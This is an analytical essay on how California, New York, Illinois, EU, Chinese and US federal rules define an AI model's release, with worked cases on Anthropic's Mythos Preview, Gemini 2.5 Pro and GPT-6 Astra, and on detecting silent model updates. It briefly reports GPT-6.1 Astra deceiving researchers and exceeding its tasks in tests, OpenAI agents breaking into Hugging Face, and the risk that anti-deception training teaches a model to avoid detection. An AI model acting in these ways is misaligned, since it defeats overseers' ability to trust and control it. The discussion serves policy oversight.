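Google DeepMind's possible exception for a few trusted testers depends on both the risk and the purpose of their access. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models the company plans to deploy externally and significant agents it deploys only internally.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires Risk Reports to cover all publicly deployed models. They must cover an internally deployed model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A model in a limited preview is neither public nor purely internal, so another of the policy's rules fits it better. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's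 analysis. Anthropic included such a discussion in the system card for Mythos Preview, so in practice it treated giving partners access as a release.

### Anthropic's restricted Mythos models

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before letting employees use an early version widely. The review was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. On April 7, 42 days after internal use began, the company announced access for partners and published the system card.

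Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud services, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits. That allows heavy use for a trial, since the full $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens if partners spent it all on output.

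*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a model card without making the model available commercially. Anthropic's own wording was "generally commercially available", and "generally" matters because the company had a price list for the model, which suggests that some customers could pay for access.

Under SB 53, Anthropic very probably deployed Mythos Preview on or before April 7. The partners were third parties that received access so they could find flaws in software, and any evaluation of Mythos was a by-product. If the model's training exceeded the law's compute threshold, a transparency report was due by the time the partners got access, and the system card could serve as one. The card covers tests under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53, so the company seems to have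 assumed that the law applied. In the EU, partner access also placed the model on the market if any partner used it there.

A definition based on general availability would not have covered Mythos Preview, even though more than fifty organisations had access to it. The preview was not a brief stage before a public launch, as Anthropic later restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners too. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that Anthropic did the same with version 5.1 in September and that Mythos Preview was still open only to Glasswing partners.

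But counting a preview as a release has a drawback. If Anthropic had later opened Mythos Preview to everybody without changing it, SB 53 would not clearly have required another report beyond the one written for fifty vetted organisations. Anthropic put its tests of everyday conversations, including those on users' wellbeing and political bias, in an appendix because so few people would use the model. A less thorough company could have left those tests out.

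The EU definition has the same weakness, since only the first supply places a model on the market. The Code of Practice partly compensates, because a material change in how people use a model can require a new assessment. The federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives deals with the problem more directly. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of weights and a new feature. Opening a restricted model to the public isn't on the list, but it seems at least as large a change as adding a feature.

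### Who decides when a tester is also a customer

Mythos is a fairly easy case, because the partners had work of their own to do. Many early-access programmes are less clear. Suppose Heron's forty preview companies pay the normal price, build Heron into their own products and fill in a monthly questionnaire for the developer. The developer calls the programme a beta test.

In SB 53, the "primary purpose" is the purpose of making the model available, so the developer's purpose is mainly what counts. That helps the developer, which may sincerely want the feedback, but a court would probably infer the purpose from the arrangement. It could look at who pays, whether customers may use the model's answers in their business, whether access ends with the test, and what the developer does with the feedback. By these standards the questionnaire looks secondary, and Heron's developer has deployed the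 model.

Now suppose that the forty companies spend two weeks running tasks the developer chose, report every failure and then lose access. This is evaluation, even if a few employees also ask Heron to tidy up their emails, because the word "primary" allows some ordinary use. New York's original exception didn't include that word, so a mixed programme would have been harder to defend there.

The developer first decides for itself whether the exception applies. SB 53 doesn't require it to tell anyone that it is relying on the exception or to record its reasons. The Attorney General could challenge the decision, but would first have to learn of the programme, and early-access customers often sign confidentiality agreements. A developer that misdescribed a programme might also break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework. However, the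 ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and describing a programme as a "beta test" will often qualify.

The penalties are also modest for companies of this size. In New York, a large developer that wrongly relied on the exception and published no report would face up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Legislature's text. The 2025 version set maximums ten times as high.

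Auditors in Illinois may provide an independent opinion on such cases. From 2028, large developers in the state must pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with several duties, including the duty to publish a report when they deploy a model. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. To confirm that a developer published every report it owed, an auditor must decide which early-access programmes were really tests, so it would have good reason to ask for the contracts.

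### Unnamed models and government users

Public comparison sites show visitors anonymous answers from two models and ask which is better. Developers sometimes enter unreleased models under code names. For example, a version of GPT-4o appeared on Chatbot Arena as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" shortly before its launch in May 2024.

If Heron's developer did this, it probably wouldn't count as deploying the model under SB 53, because the main purpose would be evaluation. Oddly, the law would then require a report before one carefully chosen bank used Heron for its own work, but not before thousands of anonymous visitors asked it anything they liked. Developers would reply that visitors can't choose the model and get only a few answers from it, so it would be of little use to a criminal. That is a fair point about a short test on one site, but it is weaker if the test runs for months, and the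 exception has no time limit. The same argument applies to A/B tests in a developer's own app.

The EU might treat the comparison site differently. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU in a chatbot on a website, and supplying it for free still counts. The developer would have to argue that an unnamed candidate is like a pre-production unit sent out for testing, or that the test isn't a commercial activity. The second argument is hard for a company that uses the votes to choose which model to sell.

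Governments can be testers or users. The state laws exempt access for evaluation, which covers a public institute that measures Heron's hacking skills. The exemption has no special rule for governments, so it does not cover a defence agency that uses Heron to protect its own networks. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, but this affects what a developer has to assess, not whether it has deployed the model.

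This could complicate the voluntary US scheme that gives the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. No report is due if an agency spends the month testing Heron, but if it starts using Heron for its own work in the second week, the developer has arguably deployed a model that almost nobody knows about. The developer could redact its report to protect national security, but SB 53 would still require it to publish the rest and to describe and justify the redactions as far as those security concerns permit. Even a redacted report would reveal that the model exists.

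| Who gets Heron, and why | California, New York and Illinois | New York's original text | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected customers, for their own work | Deployed | Deployed | On the market if they use it in the EU |
| Paying customers in a "beta test" | Depends on the primary purpose | Probably deployed if they also use it for their own work | Probably on the market |
| Visitors to a comparison site, without its name | Probably not deployed | Probably not deployed | Arguable |
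| A government institute, for evaluation | Not deployed | Not deployed | Probably not on the market |
| A US agency, for its own work | Deployed | Deployed, unless the law required the access | Probably not on the market |
| Employees, for ordinary work | Not deployed | Deployed | Depends on the work |
| Employees, to build a successor | Not deployed | Arguably deployed | Disputed |

### Use inside the company

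SB 53 regulates employees' use of a model even though it doesn't count that use as deployment. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law doesn't define "extensively". Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before what it called widespread internal use, so some employees had probably been working with the model already.

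A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. New York and Illinois have the same default but require the state office to agree to any other schedule. All three states exempt the summaries from their public records laws.

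The summaries are due on a fixed schedule, whatever the developer does with its models. If Anthropic had sent one on February 20, 2026, four days before wide internal use of Mythos Preview began, the next would have been due on May 20, when the system card had already been public for six weeks. A state can use the summaries to follow how internal risks develop, but it doesn't get a chance to object before a model goes into use. The duty also covers only existing assessments, so a developer that made none would have nothing to summarise, although it would probably be breaking its own framework.

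New York and Illinois each impose one duty that doesn't depend on release. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, so the duty applies even if only employees use the model. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the state would learn little about the model from it.

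The EU approach depends on what employees use the model for. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. Conversely, the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

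If Heron screens job applicants for the company's Dublin office, it affects people's rights, so it counts as released. If it handles every refund request from the chat app's customers in Europe, it is probably essential to the service, so it probably counts too. Drafting the minutes of internal meetings neither affects people's rights nor is essential to the service.

### A model used only for research

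Legal scholars disagree about whether the EU rules apply to a model that a company uses only for research, such as work on its next model.

The case against counting internal use as a release rests mostly on the wording of the Act. Making a model available means supplying it on the Union market, and a company that keeps a model to itself isn't supplying it. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines are not binding, and their example about internal processes comes from a recital, which EU courts don't allow to override an article. If the research takes place in San Francisco, any connection with the Union market is hard to find.

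The case for inclusion starts with the word "essential". A company that relies on Heron to write and test the code for its next product is using Heron in a process essential to that product. On this reading, the research exclusion covers prototypes that are themselves being researched, and Heron is now a finished tool for researching something else. Supporters can also argue that the exclusion would otherwise cover some of the most capable models for as long as their developers chose not to sell them.

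The narrower reading seems stronger for now, because "supply" is the central word in the definition and an internal research tool isn't naturally described as supplied. That reading would be harder to defend if a company could no longer build its products without the model. The European Commission could still decide either way, since it says its examples need case-by-case assessment.

The answer matters most for a model the company never sells, because it determines whether the provider's duties apply at all. If Heron later goes on sale in the EU, its lifecycle under the guidelines began with the pre-training run, and the dispute is only about when the duties started. The answer also matters to outsiders, even if they never use the model. In July 2026, models under test affected computer systems outside the companies testing them.

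### Several clocks for one model

Anthropic's pledges of November 30, 2026 treat these audiences separately. The pause on general release will last until the company has improved its filters against misuse. Eadicicco reported that the purpose is to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The experimental 14-day wait covers only research on making models more capable.

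Another measure comes before there is any model to release, so no definition of release affects it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

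Suppose that Heron's developer had made the same two pledges about finished models, and that it considered Heron's training complete on March 9.

| Use of Heron | What has to happen first | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary work | Nothing under the two pledges | March 9 |
| Capabilities research | 14 days after training | March 23 |
| Preview for forty companies | A transparency report under SB 53 | April 20, as planned |
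| General availability | Better filters against misuse | No fixed date |

No single release date could do all this. If the 14 days ran from general availability, researchers might have spent months using Heron to build its successor before the wait began. If the pause on general release covered every kind of access from March 9, the company couldn't offer a preview to the organisations best placed to fix the weaknesses Heron finds.

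The categories still need definitions. An employee could use Heron on March 10 to repair the billing system but not to design a better training method. But making the company's computing cluster run faster would help both the chat app and the researchers, and the company would have to decide for itself which kind of work that was. Because the pledge refers to "general release", Anthropic could also preview its next model with fifty vetted organisations, or five hundred, without breaking it.

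*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement. Investors may have expected the pause to cost the company little, perhaps because sales to selected customers would continue. But the rise could equally have reflected other parts of the announcement, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought about the pause.

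### A safety measure or a release under another name

The EU Code of Practice supports previews. Its examples of safety mitigations include staged access, such as limiting an API to vetted users and widening access gradually as monitoring results come in.

By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical software. If Anthropic had opened it to everybody that day, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws at the same time as defenders. The preview gave defenders a head start, and Anthropic planned to use what it learned to build safeguards for later models. Nine weeks later, it launched the filtered Fable 5 to the public. A rule that made previews as burdensome as public launches might have led the company to keep the model to itself or release it publicly without a preview.

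Critics can reply that Anthropic was selling access to a model it considered too dangerous for the public. Limiting who can buy access lowers the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it, since a partner's employee can abuse the model and a thief can steal a partner's login details. A preview also gives some of the world's largest companies a tool that their smaller competitors can't buy. And if previews don't count as releases, a developer can earn money from a model for as long as it likes without having to tell the public anything about it.

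These views are partly compatible, because a preview can be both a good safety measure and a release to its participants. A duty to publish information should therefore apply once the first customer uses the model for real work, as it does under SB 53. This burden is manageable, since Anthropic published 244 pages about Mythos Preview on the day it announced the partners' access.

A compulsory waiting period is different, because a wait before the preview would also delay the defenders. It makes more sense to require the wait before general access and let the preview take place during it. The regulator would then need a way to tell when a preview has in effect become general access. It has once any company that can pay is able to join, so the regulator can look at whether the developer still rejects applicants for safety reasons. The number of customers is a poor guide, because fifty companies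 can have a million employees between them.

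## Which day counts as the release date

After deciding whose access counts, a regulator must still decide which day is the release date. Kestrel, a second invented model, comes from a developer whose chat app has 500 million users. The developer starts an A/B test on 1% of them on March 1, opens a paid preview for selected companies on March 10, and announces the model on March 12. It starts a staged rollout on March 16, reaches 10% of users the next day, and gives everyone outside the EU access on March 20. Users in France get access on April 9.

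Now suppose that a law requires 30 days' notice before a release.

| What counts as the release | Date | Notice due | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside user | March 1 | January 30 | Covers candidates the developer will drop |
| First customer to pay for the model | March 10 | February 8 | Misses free models |
| Public announcement | March 12 | February 10 | Misses unannounced updates |
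| Access for 10% of users | March 17 | February 15 | A developer can stop at 9% |
| General availability | March 20 | February 18 | A developer can postpone it indefinitely |
| First availability in France | April 9 | March 10 | Ignores use everywhere else |

A first-user rule gives the regulator 19 more days of warning than a rule based on general availability. The case for it is that the 1% test alone reaches 5 million people, and a criminal among them can misuse Kestrel as easily as one who gets it on March 20. But developers often run such tests to choose between candidates. If Kestrel was one of four candidates, the developer had to send four notices on January 30, three of them for models that nobody will use after March. It also had to freeze all four a month before the test, or the regulator would have examined versions that users never got.

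A rule based on payment has to specify what the customer pays for. Many people in the A/B test probably subscribe to the app, so they are paying users on March 1, although none of them chose or bought Kestrel.

A threshold based on the share of users is less precise than it looks. If the developer tests Kestrel on a different 1% of users each week for ten weeks, up to 50 million people use it in total, but no more than 5 million in any one week. The rule would have to specify whether to add the weekly groups together, and how to count people reached through the API, where a single customer may pass the model's answers on to millions.

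These difficulties mostly disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights for download. The release date is the day of the upload, because from then on anyone can copy the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025

Google and its critics disagreed over which day counted as the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On March 25, 2025, Google gave developers and paying subscribers access to a model it called Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Four days later, it began opening the model to free users, but it had not yet published a model card, the document in which it reports safety results.

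Critics pointed out that Google and other companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all "new significant model public releases". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had already tested the model for safety. Doshi described an experimental release as a way to collect feedback before a full launch, and said Google would publish the model card when the model became generally available.

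Google published a short card on April 16. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the documentation "meager". In an open letter that August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

General availability came on June 17. The card was therefore 22 days late if "release" means first public access, and 62 days early if it means general availability.

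Google's position is weak for a model that anyone with the free app could use within a week, though it would be convincing for a small test with users who had agreed to take part. Calling the model "experimental" warned people that it might be unreliable but did nothing to limit misuse. If SB 53 had applied at the time, Google would have had to argue that its main purpose in opening the model to the public was to evaluate it. That argument would have been hard to maintain for the 84 days between March 25 and June 17.

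OpenAI handled a similar rollout differently in 2026. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on September 3. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that at first only businesses had access, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the first day, when only the first and smallest group had access.

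Six days later, OpenAI revised the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The first businesses to get Astra had to decide how far to trust it before that caution appeared. A publication deadline ensures only that some version of the report exists by that day, and that version may lack cautions like this one.

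### A/B tests and staged rollouts under the law

Kestrel's A/B test probably falls under the state laws' exception for evaluation, because the developer is using it to decide whether to ship. If the companies in the March 10 preview do ordinary work with the model, the exception doesn't cover the preview, and the report is due that day.

Without a preview, the report would be due on March 16, when the rollout starts. By then the developer has decided to ship Kestrel and is spreading out the launch as a precaution. But the first stage of a rollout and an A/B test can look identical to outsiders. Each might give the same model to 1% of users, and the developer might stop either one if complaints rise.

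An investigator would have to look at internal records to tell a test from a rollout. A test normally has a comparison group, a question to answer and an end date, while a rollout has a schedule for reaching everybody. But a test can turn into a rollout. If the developer likes the results on March 8 and leaves the 5 million users on Kestrel, it is no longer evaluating much and has arguably deployed the model that day, even though users would see no change.

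For an update to an existing model, the developer must also have decided that the change is substantial. An A/B test of a modest update could therefore be exempt on two grounds, and the developer is the first to judge whether each applies.

The EU has no such exception, so a test that included French users could have set Kestrel's EU date at March 1. A developer can avoid this by leaving EU users out of its tests. If the candidate comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU, neither the test nor the rollout is a new placing on the market.

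Location matters less under California's law, because the definition of "deploy" in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) does not specify where the third party must be. On its face, a preview for a bank in Tokyo counts as deployment.

### The clocks already running

| Rule | Duty | Deadline | Effect of an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Publish a transparency report | By the moment of deployment | New report if the model is "substantially modified" |
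| EU Code of Practice | Confirm the company's safety framework | Two weeks before placing on the market, or earlier | None by itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Give the AI Office a model report | By the day of placing on the market, with a possible delay | New report first if a deliberate change undermines the old reasons for accepting the risk |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will | None if the provider has already notified |
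| US Executive Order 14409 | Give the government access, voluntarily | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Not addressed |
| China's rules on generative AI | Assess and file a public service | In practice, before public launch | Amended filing, and sometimes a new assessment |

California lets a developer publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the public may get no advance warning of a release. The law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's report as due "before deploying", but it also notes that New York borrowed California's language, which allows both at once.

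California law requires the report to include the model's release date but does not define that term. Kestrel's developer could publish its report on March 10 for the preview companies and list March 20 as the release date. Neither date would be false, but anyone using these reports to measure how long developers wait between testing and release would be comparing different events.

The EU deadlines appear to give more warning. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, a developer must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. For Kestrel's launch in France, that deadline is March 26. The developer then has five business days to show the framework to the AI Office, which might see it only a week before the launch. A framework describes how a developer manages risk across its models, so if Kestrel's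 developer already has one, it can meet this deadline without doing anything new for Kestrel.

The report on Kestrel itself is due on April 9, the day of the French launch. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come 15 business days later, around April 30, so the office could receive the test results three weeks after the public gets the model. The developer must still finish its assessment before the launch and send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for accepting the risks.

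China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to a company only once it offers a model to the public in mainland China. A public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration. The Interim Measures refer to older rules on algorithms, which allow ten working days after launch for the filing, but in practice the authorities have expected chatbots to complete the process before launch. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to invited testers in March 2023 and to the general public on August 31, after getting approval.

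In China, if an update changes the details in a provider's filing, the provider must amend the filing within ten working days. Under rules from 2018, it also needs a new security assessment if new functions or technology greatly change the service's power to influence opinion. A snapshot that is much better at hacking but no more persuasive might not meet that condition.

### The federal 30 days

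Published accounts of the main American arrangement for advance government access to AI models disagree about which release its 30-day period is counted from. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* counts back from public release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) counts from the first release to trusted partners, which matches the order's text in the Federal Register. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer that gave the government one day of access would satisfy the wording.

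The choice of release date would have mattered for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that OpenAI planned an open launch for June 26, 2026. At the government's request, OpenAI instead began that day with a preview for a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. To have a full 30 days before the preview, the government would have needed access from May 27, six days before the president signed the order. To have 30 days before July 8, it would have needed access from June 8.

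The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, considers the result effectively a licensing system. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen a competitor lose access to its customers, so it had little reason to risk refusing. If a developer needs permission in practice, the wording of "30 days before release" hardly matters, because the release date depends on when officials stop objecting.

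Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the White House still had not published the framework that is supposed to fill in the details. People briefed on the text told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models. One person quoted in Axios' second *Scoop* (2026), from September, summed up the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

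That may work for GPT-6, but it doesn't help with a new snapshot of a model that officials examined two months earlier. The executive order doesn't mention updates either. Earlier agreements with two companies were better suited to updates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to "major new models" both before and after public release. Access after release lets testers follow a model as it changes, although they would still have to find out that it had changed.

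The Congressional Research Service also warns that the voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a developer declines to take part or the review is too short. Bills in Congress would require some models to be evaluated before deployment. A compulsory scheme would need a clearer starting point than the voluntary one has, because a developer could face a penalty for counting from the wrong day.

### Whether a revised candidate restarts the clock

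A notice period assumes that the developer releases the model it gave notice of, but launch plans can change. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

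If a 30-day rule had been in force and OpenAI had given notice of GPT-6.1 on September 10, would that notice have covered GPT-6.2?

If notice attaches to a name, the notice for GPT-6.1 would not cover GPT-6.2, but OpenAI could have kept the name GPT-6.1 for the repaired model and used the old notice. If notice attaches to exact weights, any further training starts a new period. Under the EU's approach, whether a new period starts depends on the pre-training run. OpenAI has described large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra", which suggests that later versions build on a common base. If GPT-6.2 shares that base with the model released on September 3, a period tied to placing on the market would not have restarted for GPT-6.2.

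Restarting the notice period after every change can seriously delay the release of a repaired model, and it makes developers less eager to keep testing once the period has begun. Suppose Kestrel's developer gives notice, finds a fault on day 25 and needs five days to fix it. It can release the faulty version on day 30 or the repaired one on day 60, so a five-day repair delays the release by a month.

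If the waiting period never restarts, a developer could keep training during it and release a much stronger model than the one it submitted. Federal officials seem to have had this in mind at the August meetings, where, according to Axios, they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release.

A changed model should keep its place in the queue unless the change could add risk. It should keep its place after a repair that only blocks a known attack, but not after further training that makes it better at hacking. GPT-6.2 is harder to classify because its predecessor's fault was deception. Training a model not to deceive its testers may teach it to be honest, or it may teach it to avoid getting caught. A regulator would therefore have good reason to review GPT-6.2 again even if it were no more capable than its predecessor.

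In this case, a second notice need not have delayed the release. OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 by September 29, more than a month before the November release. If GPT-6.2 was close to its final form by mid-October, a 30-day notice period would have fitted into the schedule.

A model that is never released can also leave very little public record. SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a model, but OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 before launch. The public learned of the deception from a newspaper. A notice rule could have put the model on file with a regulator, but only if it required the developer to explain a withdrawal.

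The question is simpler when a model is withdrawn after release and later returns. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, public access ended on June 12, and Anthropic was offering the model again by August. A rule based on first availability would keep June 9 as the release date. That is reasonable if the model came back unchanged, because the developer would have nothing new to report. If it came back with weaker filters, a regulator should treat the return as a new release.

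### Clocks that start with training

Developers can easily move a release date because they decide who gets a model and what to call each stage. Training dates are harder to move because a large run needs expensive computers, reserved in advance, for weeks or months, and a company cannot relabel the run as a "preview".

The EU's duty to notify the European Commission makes use of this, because the two weeks can start when a provider estimates the compute before the pre-training run. Suppose Heron's developer estimated on September 1 that the model would pass the threshold, and began the run on October 1. Its notice was due on September 15, before training started and 241 days before the model reached general availability on May 14.

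That notice also brings forward another deadline. The Code requires a developer to confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. For Heron, the four weeks end on October 13, months before anyone outside the company could use the model. The two-week deadline comes first only when a developer notifies the Commission less than six weeks before the launch, which might happen if late post-training pushed a model over the threshold.

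Deadlines tied to training also have loopholes. A developer whose estimate is just below the threshold doesn't have to notify yet, and even an honest estimate can be far off. The end of training is also much vaguer than the start. Under a pledge like Anthropic's 14-day wait, a less scrupulous company could declare training complete early, wait two weeks, and then add a last round of reinforcement learning. Training is also harder for outsiders to monitor, because few of them can see a run begin, while anyone can see a public launch.

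The larger limitation is that a training date is a poor guide to when a product will appear. A developer might release a model the week it is ready or use it internally for half a year. The Commission's guidelines list the compute estimate and the method behind it among the things a notification should cover, but not a planned launch date.

Pausing training doesn't stop product releases either. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra to the first customers six days later. The two-week pause may have delayed that launch, since some of the halted training was for Astra, but the longer restriction applied to future versions.

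A regulator that learns of a model before training starts has months to hire testers and prepare evaluations. But it also needs notice of the release to tell hospitals how long they have to repair their software before attackers can use the model.

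## Whether outsiders can tell that a model has changed

Unlike a public launch, an update to a model that keeps its old name may go unnoticed by hospitals and regulators. If only the developer can see that a model has changed, a rule that treats some updates as releases depends on the developer to report those updates.

This can also hamper an investigation after something goes wrong. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrections. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

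### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall published their Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven that host models for others, such as Replicate and Amazon's Bedrock.

The scorecard has 29 questions about each provider. They include whether customers can tie their software to one exact model version, whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour, and whether a safety report identifies the version it tested. Four separate questions cover hosts. One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author audited the evidence for each score but did not rescore the providers, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched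 for counterexamples, which makes the zeros more reliable than the totals.

The mean score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Two questions apply only to companies with a chatbot, so Cohere was scored out of 35, and its 22 points were a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's. A high total doesn't mean outsiders can check much, since providers also earn points for things like giving long notice before they retire a model.

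| What an outsider might look for | Providers that offer it |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can fix on | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
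| A way to match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Eight of the nine providers keep a changelog, but most entries cover launches and prices. Three or four of the nine document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The paper gives four in a sentence but 3/9 in the code beside it, and none of its tables includes this item.

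It can be hard to match a model to its published evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports safety scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic is more specific, stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the card's figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Customers also can't confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the card.

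### Aliases, snapshots and hashes

DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" dates from May 2024 and has referred to ten releases. These were not silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because DeepSeek listed them in its release notes. Outsiders know the number only from those notes, so the count would miss any unlisted changes DeepSeek made between releases.

The same model name can also mean different things at different companies. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in the low-precision MXFP4 format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Microsoft's Azure, unlike OpenAI's own API, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

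A dated snapshot is a stronger promise than an alias that the model won't change, but customers still have to trust the provider to keep that promise. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to some API answers to help customers notice changes in the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names, including the dated snapshots, referred to a configuration stable enough for a safety finding to keep applying to it.

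Replicate, one of the hosts, does better. It identifies each version by a content hash, or digital fingerprint, of its files and keeps old versions available. A researcher who tests a model can write down the hash and return to the identical files a year later. Other companies could do the same without giving away secrets, because nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a hash. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version whose hash it displays. Replicate's advantage doesn't show in the scorecard, where it and five other hosts all scored three out of four.

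### How a test from outside works

Without proof from the provider, an outsider can compare a model's answers at two different times. Models choose their words partly at random, so one different answer means little. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and settings.
2. Send each prompt many times and save the answers.
3. Do the same again later.
4. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ.
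5. Shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and measure the difference again. Repeat this about a thousand times.

If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones did, the model has probably changed.

Suppose an auditor asks Heron the same yes-or-no question 100 times in June and 100 times in August, and gets 70 "yes" answers in June and 55 in August. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the 200 answers and splits them into two groups of 100. In about 4% of these splits, the groups differ by at least 15 "yes" answers. This is below the common threshold of 5%, so the auditor reports a change.

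The threshold is also the rate of false alarms, so an auditor who runs such a test every day for a year should expect about 18 alarms from a model that never changes. If Heron changes on six days and the test catches four of those changes, about 18 of the 22 alarms are false. The auditor can repeat the test with fresh answers after each alarm. If the errors in the two tests are independent, this leaves about one false alarm a year, but the second test will also miss some real changes that the first one caught.

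### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

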